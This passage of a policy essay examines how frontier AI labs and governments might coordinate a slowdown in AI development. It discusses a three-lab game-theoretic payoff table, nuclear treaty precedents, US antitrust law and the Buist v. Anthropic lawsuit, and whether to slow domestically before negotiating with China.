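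A leader can gain from a limit that keeps competitors in the same order. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Tests and audits also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But the leader's motive doesn't settle whether a limit would make AI safer, and some limits would hold the leader back most. A waiting period that applies only to models more capable than any before them restrains the leader while others catch up. A pause that the leader takes alone reduces its lead directly. One way to test whether a leader wants limits to protect its position is to see whether it supports rules that would let its rivals get closer.

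Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas evaluators a company invites may depend on it for access and hope to work there later. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to admit evaluators, which Amodei also supports.

### From one to all

A developer can avoid the disadvantage of slowing down alone by promising to slow down only if others do, much as Bova and colleagues proposed for the windfall clause. The difficult part is deciding how many others must slow down before the promise takes effect.

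The next table uses the three-lab example from Gan's model, in which the prize is worth 3 and each lab has a business worth 1. The payoffs account for delay and the chance of disaster. Gan reports the probabilities when none, one or all three labs hold back, and the other figures are approximate, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Labs that almost stop capability research | Probability of catastrophe | Payoff to each lab that holds back | Payoff to each lab that doesn't |
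|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | | 0.5 |
| One | 57% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Two | 17% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| All three | 6% | 1.6 | |

A lab that holds back alone ends up worse off than in the race, while its rivals' payoffs double. If two labs hold back together, they do better than in the race, even though the third doesn't join them. The third lab no longer has a close competitor, so it cuts its research share to about 4 percent. In this example, an agreement could start with two labs and still bring most of the benefit.

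Keeping the agreement together is harder. Either of the two labs could raise its payoff from 0.8 to 1.0 by leaving, and the third lab's payoff would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 if it joined. An agreement that starts without everyone therefore needs penalties for members that leave and some way to make staying out less profitable. The agreement would also work less well if the outsider faced a strong foreign rival, because the outsider would still have someone to race against.

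The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of waiting for everyone. It bans all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Negotiators chose countries that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors. The list covered every country likely to build a bomb, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. India, which objected to being on the list, never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. About 180 countries have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

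The treaty has been of some use. It led to a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and in the two decades after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have tested. But countries that observe the ban do so voluntarily, and the on-site inspections the treaty provides for can't begin until it takes effect.

Other treaties set lower thresholds for taking effect. The Partial Test Ban needed only its three original signatories. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of world use of the chemicals it limited. An AI agreement could likewise take effect once its members controlled a certain share of the computing power used for frontier research. That would cover most of that research without giving any one company a veto, but the members would need reliable figures for everyone's computing power,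 including that of companies outside the agreement.

A government can avoid the problem for companies within its reach, because a law binds them whether or not they agree, and they cannot opt out when it becomes inconvenient. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A law could provide such pacing. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

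### The antitrust obstacle

No court could object when Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competing companies. A pact to slow development can look like an agreement to sell customers a worse product.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

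According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It then cites OpenAI's later statement that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The complaint doesn't claim that their safety concerns are false.

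According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. American courts also generally allow competitors to copy one another if they have not agreed to do so. That leaves some room for Osgood's kind of reciprocity, but his method requires the first side to announce its step and publicly invite others to match it. The plaintiffs want a court to treat such an invitation, and the replies to it, as a conspiracy. If they succeed, companies will have a reason to stay silent about pacing, and rivals are less likely to respond to a first step that nobody explains.

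Few people outside the companies want a broad exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a group of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another doubted that the law allows regulators to weigh safety against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, a professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected the argument.

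Officials have been more hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

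Companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. A letter could reassure companies that want to share safety tests or agree on how to audit computing power. A joint limit on speed is riskier because it slows improvement of the product itself, and a letter would not stop customers from suing. The safest legal route to a common speed limit is a law that imposes one. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they don't object to companies asking for such a law.

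### Slowing at home first, or a deal with China first

A law that binds every American company still leaves out China. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so slowing down at home cannot be enough alone.

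Amodei also puts domestic measures before an agreement with China, but he rejects a pause. He wrote in September that he expected some agreements sooner than others. According to ABC News, the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be even harder.

The case for negotiating with China before slowing down is that the lead gives the United States something to bargain with. If the United States slows down first, China can get part of what it wants without giving up anything. NATO used this reasoning in 1979, when it decided to station new American missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limits. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and the INF Treaty followed four years later. But a country may come to want to keep its bargaining chip,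 as the United States did with multiple warheads. AI would be especially hard to trade away, because by the time the talks ended, companies and their customers would depend on the income and services it provided.

The size of the first step matters more than this disagreement suggests. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, a delay of two or three days uses up about 1 percent of it, so the United States could take many such steps while it negotiated and still be ahead. A six-month halt to all research could use up the whole lead, which makes it much riskier than a short delay if China has promised nothing. The United States can therefore adopt small domestic limits before any deal, and these would give its officials practice in checking compliance before they asked China to accept the same checks.

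Congress could also write the condition into the law. American companies would start with a modest limit, which would tighten if China accepted a matching one and loosen if there were good evidence that China was racing. The United States could then act without waiting for a treaty and still keep some bargaining power. But companies that wanted a looser limit would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, as the US Air Force once exaggerated Soviet missile numbers. Someone with no stake in the answer would therefore have to judge the evidence.
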